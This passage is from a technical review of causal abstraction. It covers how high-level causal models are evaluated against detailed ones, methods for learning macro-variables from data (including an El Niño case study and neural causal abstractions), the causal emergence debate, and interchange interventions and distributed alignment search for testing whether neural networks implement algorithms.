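In the lamp example, the direct route from do(switch = on) gives "on" with certainty. The route through the trivial model loses the setting and gives "on" and "off" with equal probability. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the two results is 0.56, so the information loss is large even though the inconsistency is 0. In general, information loss is at least as large as each of the other three measures.

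A large information loss can be acceptable. If both taps deliver two litres a minute, the averages form an exact high-level model, but we cannot use it to work out how the water divides between the tanks. This increases the information loss, even though the purpose of averaging was to ignore that division. The measure is useful when someone has to turn the high-level prediction back into low-level values.

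A simulation by Zennaro and colleagues shows the difference. They took a detailed model of lung cancer and chose a simple model of smoking and health twice, once to minimise inconsistency and once to minimise information loss. They then compared two uses:

- The first use was to predict a health index. For non-smokers, the choice based on inconsistency gave a probability of 0.600 where the detailed model gave 0.607. The choice based on information loss gave 0.498 against 0.413.
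- The second was to replace part of the detailed model in a calculation of the risk of car accidents. The correct values were 0.679 for non-smokers and 0.766 for smokers. The choice based on information loss gave 0.427 and 0.680, and the one based on inconsistency gave 0.256 and 0.341.

Each criterion did better on the use it was designed for. Even the better choice for the second use had a large error of 0.25 for non-smokers.

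### Accuracy and complexity

A modeller cannot use error alone to decide how detailed a model should be, because the detailed model and the trivial model both have zero inconsistency with the detailed model. Penalising complexity breaks this tie in favour of the trivial model, and penalising information loss breaks it in favour of the detailed one.

One solution is to specify which quantity the model must predict. Suppose the modeller wants to predict Ẑ, and people open each of the unequal taps independently, for a time uniformly distributed between zero and two minutes.

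| What the model keeps | Prediction of Ẑ | Causes | Worst-case error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both taps | W₁ + 1.5W₂ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average opening time | 2.5Ŵ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Second tap only | 1 + 1.5W₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither tap | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.86 |

The trivial model now has the largest error, and using the average as the single cause gives a smaller error than using the second tap. But these errors alone still don't determine which level to use. If adding a cause is considered as bad as adding λ litres of worst-case error, the best choice is both taps when λ is below 0.5, the average when λ is between 0.5 and 2, and neither tap when λ is above 2. The value of λ has to be chosen based on the model's purpose.

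Complexity has several meanings. The average is one variable, but measuring it may require a timer on each tap, so using it can simplify calculation without reducing the measurements needed. One could also count the values a variable can take, the parameters to estimate, or the length of the shortest description of the model. Standard statistical criteria such as AIC and BIC penalise the number of parameters, but they weigh it against the fit to observed data, so they do not determine how much interventional error to accept for a simpler model.

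The ranking also depends on which interventions are allowed. If people always leave the first tap open for between 0.9 and 1.1 minutes, the model that keeps only the second tap has an error of at most 0.1, while the average has an error of up to 0.275.

Zennaro and colleagues found a similar effect in a second simulation, of how environmental factors influence lung cancer. They chose one abstraction to minimize the worst error over all high-level interventions that affect their outcomes, and another to minimize the worst error over interventions on the direct causes of each variable. For three settings of the environment, the average prediction error was 0.25 for the first abstraction and 0.15 for the second. The first did worse because it was also chosen to limit errors on interventions that did not matter for the question.

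A shorter list also saves computation. The error of an intervention on several variables cannot be calculated from the errors of intervening on each variable alone, so one has to check each combination separately. With ten high-level variables, there are 57,002 ways to choose one set of variables to intervene on and a separate set to observe. Intervening only on the direct causes of each variable and observing that variable requires at most ten comparisons.

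### When the noise changes

An abstraction error calculated for one noise distribution may be wrong for another. In the shop example, the slope between total sales and revenue changed when one product's sales became more variable, even though prices stayed the same.

*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) calls the joint distribution of the noise an environment. An exact transformation has to agree in one environment, and a uniform transformation has to agree in all of them. The paper proposes an intermediate standard, which requires agreement in every environment from a chosen set.

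To compute their abstraction error, they average the distance between the two routes over the allowed interventions in each environment, then take the largest average across a set of environments. The set contains every environment within a given radius of the observed one in Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Setting the radius to zero means trusting the data completely, while a larger radius protects against bigger changes. Their theorems help to choose the radius for a given amount of data.

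The method, DiRoCA, then searches for the state map with the smallest worst-case error. It considers only linear state maps, and only models that add an independent noise term to each equation. Felekis and colleagues report that it outperforms existing methods when the environment shifts and when the assumed causal structure or intervention map is wrong.

Changing the state map can reduce the error more than adjusting a coefficient can. In the tap example, the weighted average V = (2W₁ + 3W₂)/5 gives Ẑ = 2.5V exactly, in every environment and for every way of opening the taps.

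### Testing the measures on known systems

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* tests which of over thirty measures can detect a bad abstraction, using ten systems with an accepted high-level description. The systems include a gas of simulated particles, a population of predators and prey, several electronic circuits, and the MOS 6502 processor. For each system, the study pairs the correct description with deliberately broken versions. On a scale from 0 to 1, a good measure should score at most 0.10 on the correct description and at least 0.15 on a broken one.

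Measures based on interventions separated the two groups best. Measures of fit to observed data, of sensitivity to inputs and of shared information were less reliable, and many could not handle every type of system.

The study also proposes its own measure, the causal abstraction error, which averages the distance between the two routes over randomly sampled interventions. The error also rises when changes to the variables left out of the high-level model alter the high-level outcome.

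Six small experiments show what this test adds. In one, the high-level model is a chain X → M → Y that leaves out two variables, a and b. In the broken version, Y equals 1 if M equals 1 or if a and b differ. Since a and b are normally equal, the chain looks correct until someone changes one of them. In another, the true equations are M = 2X and Y = M + 3, while the broken high-level model has M = 3X and Y = 2M/3 + 3. Both give Y = 2X + 3, so only the value of M or an intervention on M reveals the mistake.

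Across 100 runs of each experiment, only the causal abstraction error detected all six faults. Without the test of omitted variables, it detected four. Interchange-intervention accuracy, a common measure in neural network research, detected two.

These results favour interventional measures, but the comparison was not neutral, because the same team designed both the winning measure and the faults, and chose faults that are invisible in observational data or appear only under particular interventions. Only two of the ten main systems have omitted variables, so the evidence for the part of the measure that handles them comes mostly from the small experiments. All the high-level models are deterministic. The study also takes the state map as given and acknowledges that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass.

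For most systems, about 30 sampled interventions were enough to detect a broken description, although the gas needed more. The number depends mainly on how rarely the fault appears. In a test with programs that rank the items in a list, the broken description was wrong only when the first item was the smallest, which has probability 1/ℓ in a random list of length ℓ. The number of interventions needed to detect the fault grew in proportion to ℓ. A fault that affects one intervention in 100 takes about 300 samples to detect with 95% probability. A low average error over 30 interventions is therefore weak evidence that the worst-case error is low.

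## Choosing macro-variables and learning them from data

Total cholesterol fails as a cause because it merges blood states that have different effects. Causal feature learning avoids this by grouping low-level states according to their effects. Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona developed the method in a series of papers from 2015 onwards, including *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*.

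### Grouping states by their effects

Let X be a detailed cause, such as an image with thousands of pixels, and let Y be its effect. Two values x and x′ belong to the same causal group if

P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y | do(X = x′))

The macro-variable records only which group X is in. Setting it to a given value is unambiguous, because every low-level way of doing so has the same effect on Y. For the taps that deliver two and three litres a minute, where Y is the average amount of water per tank, two settings are in the same group if they have the same value of 2W₁ + 3W₂. This gives the weighted average that made the macro-model exact.

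Finding the causal groups directly would require an experiment on every value of X. Observational groups are easier to find because a researcher can estimate them from existing data. Two values x and x′ belong to the same observational group if P(Y | X = x) = P(Y | X = x′).

For example, suppose an online shop shows each visitor one of thousands of posters. Some offer a discount, and some have a holiday theme, which the shop uses only in the busy season. Half of all visits are in that season. The probability of a purchase is 0.3, plus 0.3 if the poster offers a discount and plus 0.2 if the visit is in the busy season. The theme itself has no effect on purchases.

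| Poster | Observed probability of purchase | Probability if the shop shows the poster all year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Discount only | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Theme only | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The posters form four observational groups but only two causal ones. Each causal group consists of one or more whole observational groups. According to Chalupka and colleagues' causal coarsening theorem, this is true of almost all models, meaning the exceptions have measure zero among the possible parameter values. The shop therefore needs only four experiments, one with a poster from each observational group.

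An exception requires confounding that exactly cancels a difference in effects. If the theme lowered the probability of purchase by 0.2, posters with neither feature and posters with only the theme could both have an observed probability of 0.3, even though showing them all year would give 0.4 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but with limited data, approximate cancellation is enough to put posters with different effects in the same group.

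### The El Niño study

Chalupka, Tobias Bischoff and colleagues (2016) applied the method to climate data in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning on Microlevel Climate Data*. El Niño is a recurring state of the Pacific in which the water near the equator is unusually warm, and La Niña is its cold counterpart. The data were daily maps from 1979 to 2014, with east–west wind over the equatorial Pacific as the low-level cause and sea surface temperature as the low-level effect.

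The algorithm first learns to predict the temperature map from the wind map, and groups wind maps that lead to similar predictions. It then puts two temperature maps in the same group if one is about as common as the other under each group of winds. One of the temperature groups corresponded to El Niño and another to La Niña, although the algorithm had no information about when either had occurred. Clustering the temperature maps alone, or the wind and temperature maps jointly, did not find El Niño.

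This shows that the relation between two sets of measurements can reveal a useful macro-variable that neither set reveals alone. It does not show that the groups are causal, because the data are observational and nobody can set the winds over the Pacific to check which groups have the same effect. The coarsening theorem also assumes that the effect does not act on the cause, but sea temperature influences the wind.

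Another difficulty is that the definition requires exactly equal effects. If every wind map has a slightly different effect, each one forms its own group and the method simplifies nothing. In practice, a clustering algorithm merges maps with similar effects, and the researcher decides how many groups to keep. David Kinney and David Watson argued in 2020 that the number of groups should depend on what the user will do with the variable, since a small difference in effect can matter greatly for one decision and not at all for another.

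### Learning linear abstractions

Causal feature learning deals with one cause and one effect. *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu, 2024) covers many variables but assumes that all the equations are linear. Each high-level variable is a weighted sum of its own group of low-level variables.

The low-level equations determine which weights are possible. Suppose the causes Wⱼ have weights sⱼ, the effects Zᵢ have weights tᵢ, and Aᵢⱼ is the effect of Wⱼ on Zᵢ. Increasing Wⱼ by one unit then changes the weighted sum of the effects by t₁A₁ⱼ + t₂A₂ⱼ + …. The high-level model is exact only if this change equals m × sⱼ for every j, where m is the high-level coefficient and is the same for all j. The column-sum theorem is the special case in which the sⱼ are all equal and so are the tᵢ. The weighted average for the unequal taps, with weights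 0.4 and 0.6, satisfies the condition with m = 2.5.

Their algorithm, Abs-LiNGAM, needs a large set of low-level measurements and a smaller set in which someone has measured both levels at once. It has three steps:

1. Use the joint measurements to estimate the weights by linear regression.
2. Apply the weights to all the low-level data, and learn a causal graph for the high-level variables.
3. Use the high-level graph to narrow the search for the low-level graph.

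The second and third steps use an existing method, LiNGAM, which finds the direction of causation by assuming that the noise terms are independent and not normally distributed. Suppose X and N are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = X + N. Fitting a line to predict Y from X leaves the residual N, which is independent of X. Fitting a line to predict X from Y leaves the residual (X − N)/2, which depends on Y because it is 0 when Y is −2 or 2 but never 0 when Y is 0. Only the first residual is independent of the predictor, so X must be the cause. If X and N were normal, the residual would be independent in both directions and the method could not identify the cause.

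The third step uses the fact that a path between low-level groups normally produces a path between the corresponding high-level variables. If the high-level graph has no path from one variable to another, the algorithm does not look for low-level paths from the first variable's group to the second's. For instance, 50 low-level variables in five groups of ten form 1,225 pairs. A complete ordering of the groups determines the possible direction for the 1,000 pairs that span two groups, but not for the 225 pairs within groups. Massidda and colleagues report that restricting the search in this way makes it faster in simulations.

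The inference fails if effects cancel. If Z₁ = W and Z₂ = −W, then W has no effect on Z₁ + Z₂, so the high-level graph has no arrow even though both low-level arrows exist. Large groups also make the high-level direction harder to detect, because a sum of many independent terms is close to normal even if the terms are not.

### Neural causal abstractions

Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, drop the assumption of linearity. They build a state map from two groupings. The first sorts the low-level variables into clusters, possibly leaving some out, and each cluster becomes one high-level variable. The second sorts the possible values of each cluster into groups, and each group becomes one high-level value.

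In one example, a study of diet records the grams of carbohydrates C, fat F and protein P in a meal. These three variables form one cluster, and the high-level variable is calories, 4C + 9F + 4P. A meal of only 5 grams of carbohydrates and a meal of only 5 grams of protein both have 20 calories, so they map to the same high-level value.

This is valid only if meals with the same calories have the same effect on the outcomes in the model. Xia and Bareinboim call this the abstract invariance condition. It requires that, for every setting of the noise, replacing low-level values with others that map to the same high-level values leaves the high-level result of each cluster's equations unchanged. They prove that a high-level model can give correct answers to all observational, interventional and counterfactual questions about the high-level variables if and only if the low-level model, or another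 that gives the same answers, satisfies this condition.

When the condition holds, the high-level model is simple to construct. To calculate a high-level variable, one picks low-level values that match its high-level causes, runs the low-level equations, and maps the result to the high level, which gives the same answer for any matching values.

Total cholesterol violates the condition, but another summary of the same measurements can satisfy it. In a simplified model, LDL and HDL are each low or high, coded as 0 and 1. The probability of heart disease is 0.9 if LDL is high and HDL is low, and 0.1 otherwise. The sum has the same value for high LDL with low HDL as for low LDL with high HDL, although the probabilities of heart disease differ. The difference LDL − HDL merges only "both low" and "both high", which have the same effect. The difference works because the equations are simplified,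 and it would generally fail with more realistic ones.

In practice nobody has the low-level equations, and a high-level model fitted to observational data can still be wrong about interventions. Xia and Bareinboim describe a cancer drug that patients take in two doses, where wealthy patients are more likely to take both and also benefit more from them. The high-level variable records whether a patient took both doses. About 85% of patients who take both recover, but only 50% would recover if everyone had to take both. A high-level model in which taking both doses cures 85% of patients matches the observational data perfectly but predicts the wrong recovery rate under the intervention.

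The method therefore requires a causal graph of the clusters, which is easier to specify than a graph of every pixel or nutrient. A neural causal model represents each equation by a neural network with random inputs. The networks for two variables joined by a two-headed arrow share some of those inputs. The trained model gives correct answers to questions whose answers are determined by the graph and data. In the drug example, leaving out wealth creates a two-headed arrow between treatment and recovery, so observational data on those two variables do not determine the drug's effect.

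### Merging treatments with different effects

Learned representations that compress data heavily are likely to violate the invariance condition. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* extends the approach to these cases. In its main example, the treatment is an insurance plan and the outcome is whether the insurer approves a claim. The approval probability is 0.9 under plans 1 and 3, and 0.1 under plan 2. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive, but an analyst records only "cheap" or "expensive". There are two insurers, each with half the customers.

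| Insurer | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Share of cheap plans that are plan 1 | Approval under do(cheap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 |
| B | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 |

The intervention do(cheap) is ambiguous, so the method gives it a fixed meaning. It makes each customer's plan cheap and chooses between plans 1 and 2 in the proportions usual for that customer's insurer. More generally, it draws the missing low-level detail from its usual distribution given the variable's direct causes. Averaging over the insurers gives an approval rate of 0.5. (The paper's own calculation weights the insurers 0.7 and 0.3, which gives 0.596, but its model gives them equal weight.)

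Merging the plans also changes the causal graph. In the detailed model, the insurer influences approval only through the plan. In the merged model, it needs its own arrow to approval, because it helps determine which plan "cheap" refers to. For each merged variable X that violates the invariance condition and affects Y, the method adds arrows as follows:

- If Z causes X, add an arrow from Z to Y.
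- If Z and X share a hidden cause, add two-headed arrows between Z and Y and between X and Y.
- If X causes Z as well as Y, add a two-headed arrow between Z and Y.

With a high-level model built from the complete low-level one, an analyst can still answer every question about the high-level variables, as long as interventions have the fixed meaning above. With only data and a graph, the analyst can answer exactly those questions that are answerable by applying standard methods to the extended graph and the mapped data. In the insurance example, the analyst can calculate the effect of a cheap plan by adjusting for the insurer.

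The merged model cannot predict the effect of plan 1 alone, or of a new rule that makes every insurer sell only plan 2. The added arrows can also make some questions impossible to answer from observational data. Suppose a hidden attitude to risk influences both a customer's savings and their choice of plan. The plan's effect on approval is unconfounded in the detailed model, but after merging, the second rule adds confounding between plan type and approval that no adjustment using the data can remove.

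The meaning of do(cheap) also depends on which other variables are in the model. Suppose 80% of insurer A's customers and 20% of insurer B's have cheap plans, with the same proportions of plans 1 and 2 among them as before. If the model includes the insurer, the approval rate under do(cheap) is still 0.5. If it leaves the insurer out, the method uses the proportions among all cheap plans, 68% of which are plan 1, and the rate becomes 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.1 = 0.644. The natural macro-intervention that Zhu and colleagues propose also gives 0.644. Both rates are correct, but for different policies.

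The first experiment used images of coloured digits and kept only whether each image was light or dark. A neural model with the extended graph became more accurate with more data and had a smaller error than a model of the full images. A model with the original graph never learned the correct answer.

In the second experiment, colour and digit were confounded, so that zeros were usually red and fives usually cyan. A good model should produce cyan zeros when it is used to predict what images of fives would have looked like if the digit had been zero. An earlier version of the method could do this with a 16-dimensional representation of each image but failed with a single bit. The extended method succeeded with one bit because it also learned to generate the missing detail, so a small representation doesn't mean that the whole system is simple.

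### Discovering a high-level model from low-level data alone

The neural methods need a causal graph of the clusters, and Abs-LiNGAM needs some high-level measurements. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) learns the high-level variables and their graph from low-level measurements alone. The method assumes that low-level variables influence each other only through a small number of unobserved factors, as when many genes act together to regulate many others. Each factor is a function of the low-level variables that feed into it.

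The factors become the high-level variables. Saulus and colleagues prove that the model over the factors is a uniform transformation of the low-level model, provided a high-level intervention can change part of a factor's equation without fixing the factor's value. For example, if interventions can only set variables, removing one of two light bulbs has no counterpart in a model of the number lit, N. Here its counterpart changes N = E₁ + E₂ to N = E₂. This covers more low-level interventions, but predicting their effects requires knowing how each low-level variable enters the factor's equation.

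Data alone cannot determine the factors, because a factor could be split in two without changing any low-level variable. Saulus and colleagues therefore assume that each factor has anchors: at least one low-level variable that influences only that factor, and at least one that only that factor influences. This assumption is weaker than constructive abstraction's requirement of separate groups, because the other variables can belong to several factors. Given the low-level graph, the anchors determine which variables each factor connects, up to the order of the factors. The factors' values are determined only up to a relabelling. If the equations into or out of the factors are linear, only each factor's scale and zero point remain undetermined.

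The algorithm learns the graph and equations together by predicting each low-level variable from the factors. A theorem relates its training loss to the abstraction error, defined here as the average squared distance between the factors computed from the true low-level outcome and those that the high-level model predicts. If small changes in the inputs of the learned equations cause only proportionately small changes in their outputs, then

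abstraction error ≤ K × 2σ² × (training loss − c)

where σ² is the largest noise variance in the learned model and c depends only on the noise variances. The loss minus c is the sum of the squared prediction errors, each divided by twice the noise variance of its variable. The proof follows these errors through the graph. A wrong prediction for a low-level variable causes an error in the factors it feeds, which causes further errors downstream. Because the graph has no cycles, this process ends and K is finite.

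But K can be very large. For a chain of five factors, each linked to the next by one variable, the formula in the proof gives K = 62 if every equation has slope 1, and about 8.7 million if every slope is 2. If the variables are noisy, even a perfect model makes prediction errors, so the bound does not shrink to zero. The theorem explains why reducing the loss should help, but the bound will rarely be small enough to show that a particular model is accurate.

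The synthetic experiments used systems with 16 to 128 variables and three to eight factors, all generated to satisfy the anchor assumption. The main score was the average correlation between each true factor and the learned factor matched to it. It averaged 0.83 over 13 settings in which at least one set of equations was linear. For comparison, Saulus and colleagues deliberately mixed the factors in some settings, which gave scores between 0.58 and 0.70. When both sets of equations were nonlinear, the score was 0.63, although a measure that allows nonlinear relations gave 0.70 and 0.79 for the two sizes tested.

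They also trained five small neural networks to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6, and applied the method to the activations of each network's 96 hidden neurons. One learned factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. On the nonlinear measure, the best scores were 0.88 for divisibility by 2, 0.55 for divisibility by 6 and 0.32 for divisibility by 3. Unrelated properties, such as divisibility by 5, scored at most 0.14.

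The result for 2 is good evidence that the networks represent divisibility by 2 separately, because a factor that encoded only the final answer would have a correlation of 0.45 with it. The same factor would have a correlation of 0.63 with divisibility by 3, so the score of 0.32 for 3 is no evidence that the networks test for 3 separately. The networks may use another strategy, or the method may have missed the relevant factor. Saulus and colleagues acknowledge that the result is hard to interpret, and they leave to future work whether changing the discovered factors can control a network's output. Their identifiability theory also assumes that the number of factors is known.

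### Can a coarse description be more informative?

All these methods evaluate a simpler model by how much of the low-level model it preserves. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi (2013) claimed in *Quantifying Causal Emergence Shows That Macro Can Beat Micro* that a coarse description can contain more causal information than the detailed one. They measure this with effective information, which is the number of bits the cause gives about the effect when the cause is set to each of its possible states with equal probability. Causal emergence occurs when this number is higher for the macro-variables.

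A standard example is a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves to one of those seven at random. From the eighth, it stays where it is. If the starting state is chosen uniformly, the next state has an entropy of 3 bits, and on average 2.46 bits of uncertainty remain once the starting state is known. The effective information is therefore 0.54 bits. If we merge the first seven states into one, the system has two states that each always lead to themselves, and the effective information rises to 1 bit.

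The increase comes from changing the distribution over interventions. The detailed calculation sets the system to the eighth state one time in eight, while the coarse calculation does so half the time. Both calculations give 0.54 bits under the first distribution and 1 bit under the second. In general, merging states cannot increase the information when the distribution stays the same. Hoel's 2017 article, *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*, accepts that the choice of distribution matters and compares a macro-description to a code that makes better use of a noisy communication channel. On this view, an experimenter can use a good macro-variable to identify which differences are worth controlling.

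Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee (2022) criticize this account in *Causal Emergence: When Distortions in a Map Obscure the Territory*, partly because it permits ambiguous interventions. Suppose the seventh state in the example leads to the eighth half the time, and otherwise to one of the first seven at random. Merging the first seven states still raises the effective information, from 0.57 to 0.81 bits. But setting the system to the merged state has no single effect, because the probability of moving to the eighth state is 1/2 from the seventh state and 0 from the other six. The macro-model gives the average, 1/14, which is wrong for all seven. Causal feature learning would keep the seventh state separate.

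They also object that the result can depend on whether we drop a variable or merge states first. Suppose a system has states a, b and c, where a always leads to a, and both b and c always lead to c. If we merge a and b with equal weight, the merged state leads to itself with probability 1/2, so the macro-model gives a probability of 1/4 that the system is still there after two steps. If we first drop the intermediate step from the detailed model and then merge, the probability is 1/2, because a system that starts in a never leaves. The macro-model is wrong because it applies equal weights again at the second step, when a system that started in b has already moved to c.

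Eberhardt and Lee attribute both problems to averaging over merged states with a uniform distribution that has no basis in the system. Another doubt was whether causal emergence is peculiar to effective information. Renzo Comolatti and Hoel showed in 2022 that it is not, since more than a dozen other measures of causation can also be higher for a coarse description. However, an experimenter cannot determine from a higher score on any of these measures whether the merged states have the same effect.

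## Testing whether a neural network carries out an algorithm

Saulus and colleagues searched for high-level variables inside small neural networks without first proposing an algorithm. More often, researchers begin with an algorithm and test whether a network carries it out. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour.

### Networks and algorithms as causal models

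A neural network calculates its output in layers. Each neuron has an activation, a number that depends on the activations in earlier layers, so a trained network is a structural causal model with one equation per neuron. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives the example H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where H₁ and H₂ are whole layers. The input X serves as the noise, and nothing else in the model is random. *Causal Abstraction* notes that researchers can measure and set every variable in a network exactly, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy.

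The algorithm is the high-level model, with a variable for each intermediate result. For example, one algorithm for adding three numbers a, b and c calculates S = a + b and then O = S + c. Another calculates T = b + c and then O = a + T.

The two algorithms always give the same answer, so behaviour alone cannot show which one a network uses. This limits methods such as LIME, which explains a network by fitting a simpler model to its behaviour near a chosen input. Probing trains a separate model to predict a quantity such as a + b from the network's activations. But a probe could succeed by reading a + b from a neuron that has no outgoing connections and therefore affects nothing. To learn whether the network uses a quantity, one has to change it and observe the output.

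### An interchange intervention step by step

An interchange intervention runs a network on one input, the base, but replaces part of its internal state with the state it has on another input, the source. Consider two networks that each have two hidden neurons and an output H₁ + H₂:

- In network A, H₁ = a + b and H₂ = c.
- In network B, H₁ = b + c and H₂ = a.

The hypothesis is that H₁ holds S, the sum of the first two numbers. Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 9).

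1. Run the algorithm on the source, which gives S = 9.
2. Run the algorithm on the base with S set to 9. Since c is still 3, the prediction is 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the source and record H₁, which is 9 in network A and 14 in network B.
4. Run the network on the base with H₁ set to the recorded value. Network A outputs 9 + 3 = 12, and network B outputs 14 + 1 = 15.

Only network A matches the prediction, but one pair of inputs is weak evidence. With the source (4, 5, 6), the prediction is again 12, and both networks output 12.

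Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If a, b and c are digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of base and source. Network A matches the algorithm on every pair. Network B matches only when a and c change by the same amount from base to source, which happens in 67,000 pairs, so its accuracy is 6.7%. If we instead test the hypothesis that H₁ holds T, network B scores 100%.

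If the base and source inputs are always the same, the measure is ordinary accuracy, and both networks would score 100%. The evidence about their internal workings therefore comes entirely from mixing different inputs.

### Why single neurons rarely match variables

Network C also adds three numbers, but each of its hidden neurons mixes S and c:

- H₁ = 0.6S + 0.8c
- H₂ = −0.8S + 0.6c
- Output = 1.4H₁ − 0.2H₂

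The output equals S + c for every input. But if we take H₁ from the source (4, 5, 9), the output for the base (1, 2, 3) is 17.76 instead of 12. Over the million pairs, the accuracy is about 1.4% for H₁ and 1.1% for H₂.

Trained networks often look more like C than A. Neural network researchers have known since the 1980s that one neuron can contribute to several concepts and that one concept can be spread over many neurons. Training doesn't favor keeping each concept in its own neuron, since later layers can use any mixture of activations.

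In network C, we can still find S easily by using different coordinates. Let Y₁ = 0.6H₁ − 0.8H₂ and Y₂ = 0.8H₁ + 0.6H₂. This rotates the plane of activations so that Y₁ = S and Y₂ = c. For the base, (Y₁, Y₂) = (3, 3), and for the source it is (9, 9). Taking only Y₁ from the source gives (9, 3). Rotating back gives H₁ = 7.8 and H₂ = −5.4, and the output is 1.4 × 7.8 + 0.2 × 5.4 = 12, as the algorithm predicts.

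In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) give a similar example with two neurons that compute whether two inputs are both true. The network answers all four possible inputs correctly but fails an interchange test on its neurons. It passes when the neurons' activations are rotated by 20 degrees before the test is applied. They conclude that the network failed at first because the choice of coordinates was arbitrary.

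### Distributed alignment search

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Earlier studies tried many groups of neurons one after another, which is slow and cannot find variables that share neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation from examples.

The researcher chooses a layer, a variable of the algorithm, and a number k of dimensions for that variable. Let h(b) and h(s) be the layer's activations on the base and the source, and let R be a rotation. The method replaces the first k entries of R h(b) with those of R h(s) and rotates the result back. The rest of the network then runs as usual.

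Let P_R(o | b, s) be the probability that the network gives to output o after this intervention, and let o*(b, s) be the algorithm's output after the matching one. The training objective is to choose R to minimise

−Σ log P_R(o*(b, s) | b, s)

where the sum runs over pairs of base and source. Gradient descent changes R in small steps that reduce this total. The network's weights stay fixed, so training can only find a better way of describing the activations. For an algorithm with several intermediate variables, each variable gets its own source and its own set of dimensions.

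The researcher still has to try different values of k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, removes this step by learning a weight between 0 and 1 for each rotated dimension. The weight determines how much of that dimension's value comes from the source.

### The 2023 experiments

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on hierarchical equality. The input is four objects w, x, y and z, and the answer is True if w = x and y = z, or if neither equality holds. The natural algorithm checks whether w = x, checks whether y = z, and compares the two results. They trained a three-layer network until it solved the task perfectly, then looked in each layer for the results of the two equality checks.

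| Hypothesis or method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, both equalities | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.67 | 0.49–0.53 |
| DAS, first equality only | 0.85–0.99 | 0.54–0.65 | 0.50 |
| DAS, identity of the first object | 0.49–0.52 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Search over groups of neurons, both equalities | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The ranges cover different layer widths and numbers of dimensions. Guessing would score about 0.5. The first layer therefore appears to represent both equalities, in a form that a search over groups of neurons misses. The scores are somewhat optimistic because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the pairs used to train the rotation.

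The layer could also get a perfect score for w = x if it stored w and x separately and compared them later. Geiger and colleagues checked this by training a second rotation to find the identity of w inside the dimensions for w = x. The second rotation scored about 0.5, so those dimensions seem to hold the result of the comparison.

The same check had a different outcome in their second experiment. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another when they differ in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", for instance, and a negation in both sentences reverses the direction. A version of the language model BERT that solved this task perfectly scored 1.00 in its ninth layer for an algorithm with two variables, one for negation and one for whether the first word implies the second. But a second rotation found the identity of the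 first word inside the dimensions for the implication, with a score of 0.97 to 0.98. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the layer stored the two words and not the relation between them. (The paper prints the same scores for the search over groups of neurons in both experiments. The discussion of hierarchical equality quotes them, so the row for the language task is probably a copying error.)

### A general theory of interventions inside networks

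An ordinary intervention replaces a neuron's equation with a constant. In network C, the rotated intervention that sets Y₁ to 9 instead makes H₁ equal to 5.4 + 0.8c, which still depends on the input. The 2025 journal version of *Causal Abstraction* covers such cases with an *interventional*, a rule that takes a model's old equations and returns new ones.

This definition includes every way of turning one model into another with the same variables, so *Causal Abstraction* picks out families of interventionals that behave like ordinary interventions in two respects. Changes to different parts give the same result in either order, and a second change to the same part overrides the first. Setting individual digits of a number meets both conditions. Changing the tens digit of 352 to 7 and the units digit to 1 gives 371 in either order, and changing the tens digit again overrides the earlier change.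 Replacing a binary variable with its opposite fails the second condition, because doing it twice restores the original value.

Any family that meets the two conditions corresponds to ordinary interventions on some other set of variables. For network C, these variables are Y₁ and Y₂. An alignment map is an invertible function that rewrites the activations in terms of such variables. *Causal Abstraction* proves that rewriting a network this way always gives an exact transformation, because no information is lost. One can then check whether the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the rewritten network.

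The transformation from network to algorithm combines three simpler ones: dropping variables, merging groups of variables, and merging values. In a network that *Causal Abstraction* builds by hand for hierarchical equality, four hidden neurons belong to each of the two equalities. One drops the neurons that belong to neither, treats each group of four as one variable, and sorts its possible values into True and False. With three kinds of object there are only 81 inputs, so one can test all 6,561 pairs of base and source for each equality and all 531,441 triples for interventions on both. The network and the algorithm agree in every test.

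Trained networks rarely agree perfectly with a simple algorithm, so *Causal Abstraction* also defines approximate transformations. For these, the researcher chooses a distance, an intervention distribution, and a summary such as the average or the worst case. To compute interchange intervention accuracy, the researcher compares only the outputs, scores each test 1 or 0, and takes the average.

Several common methods then become special cases that differ in what they change and in the high-level model they assume:

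| Method | What the researcher changes | High-level model |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | The input | Input → output |
| Activation patching | Internal state, copied from another input | Any algorithm with intermediate variables |
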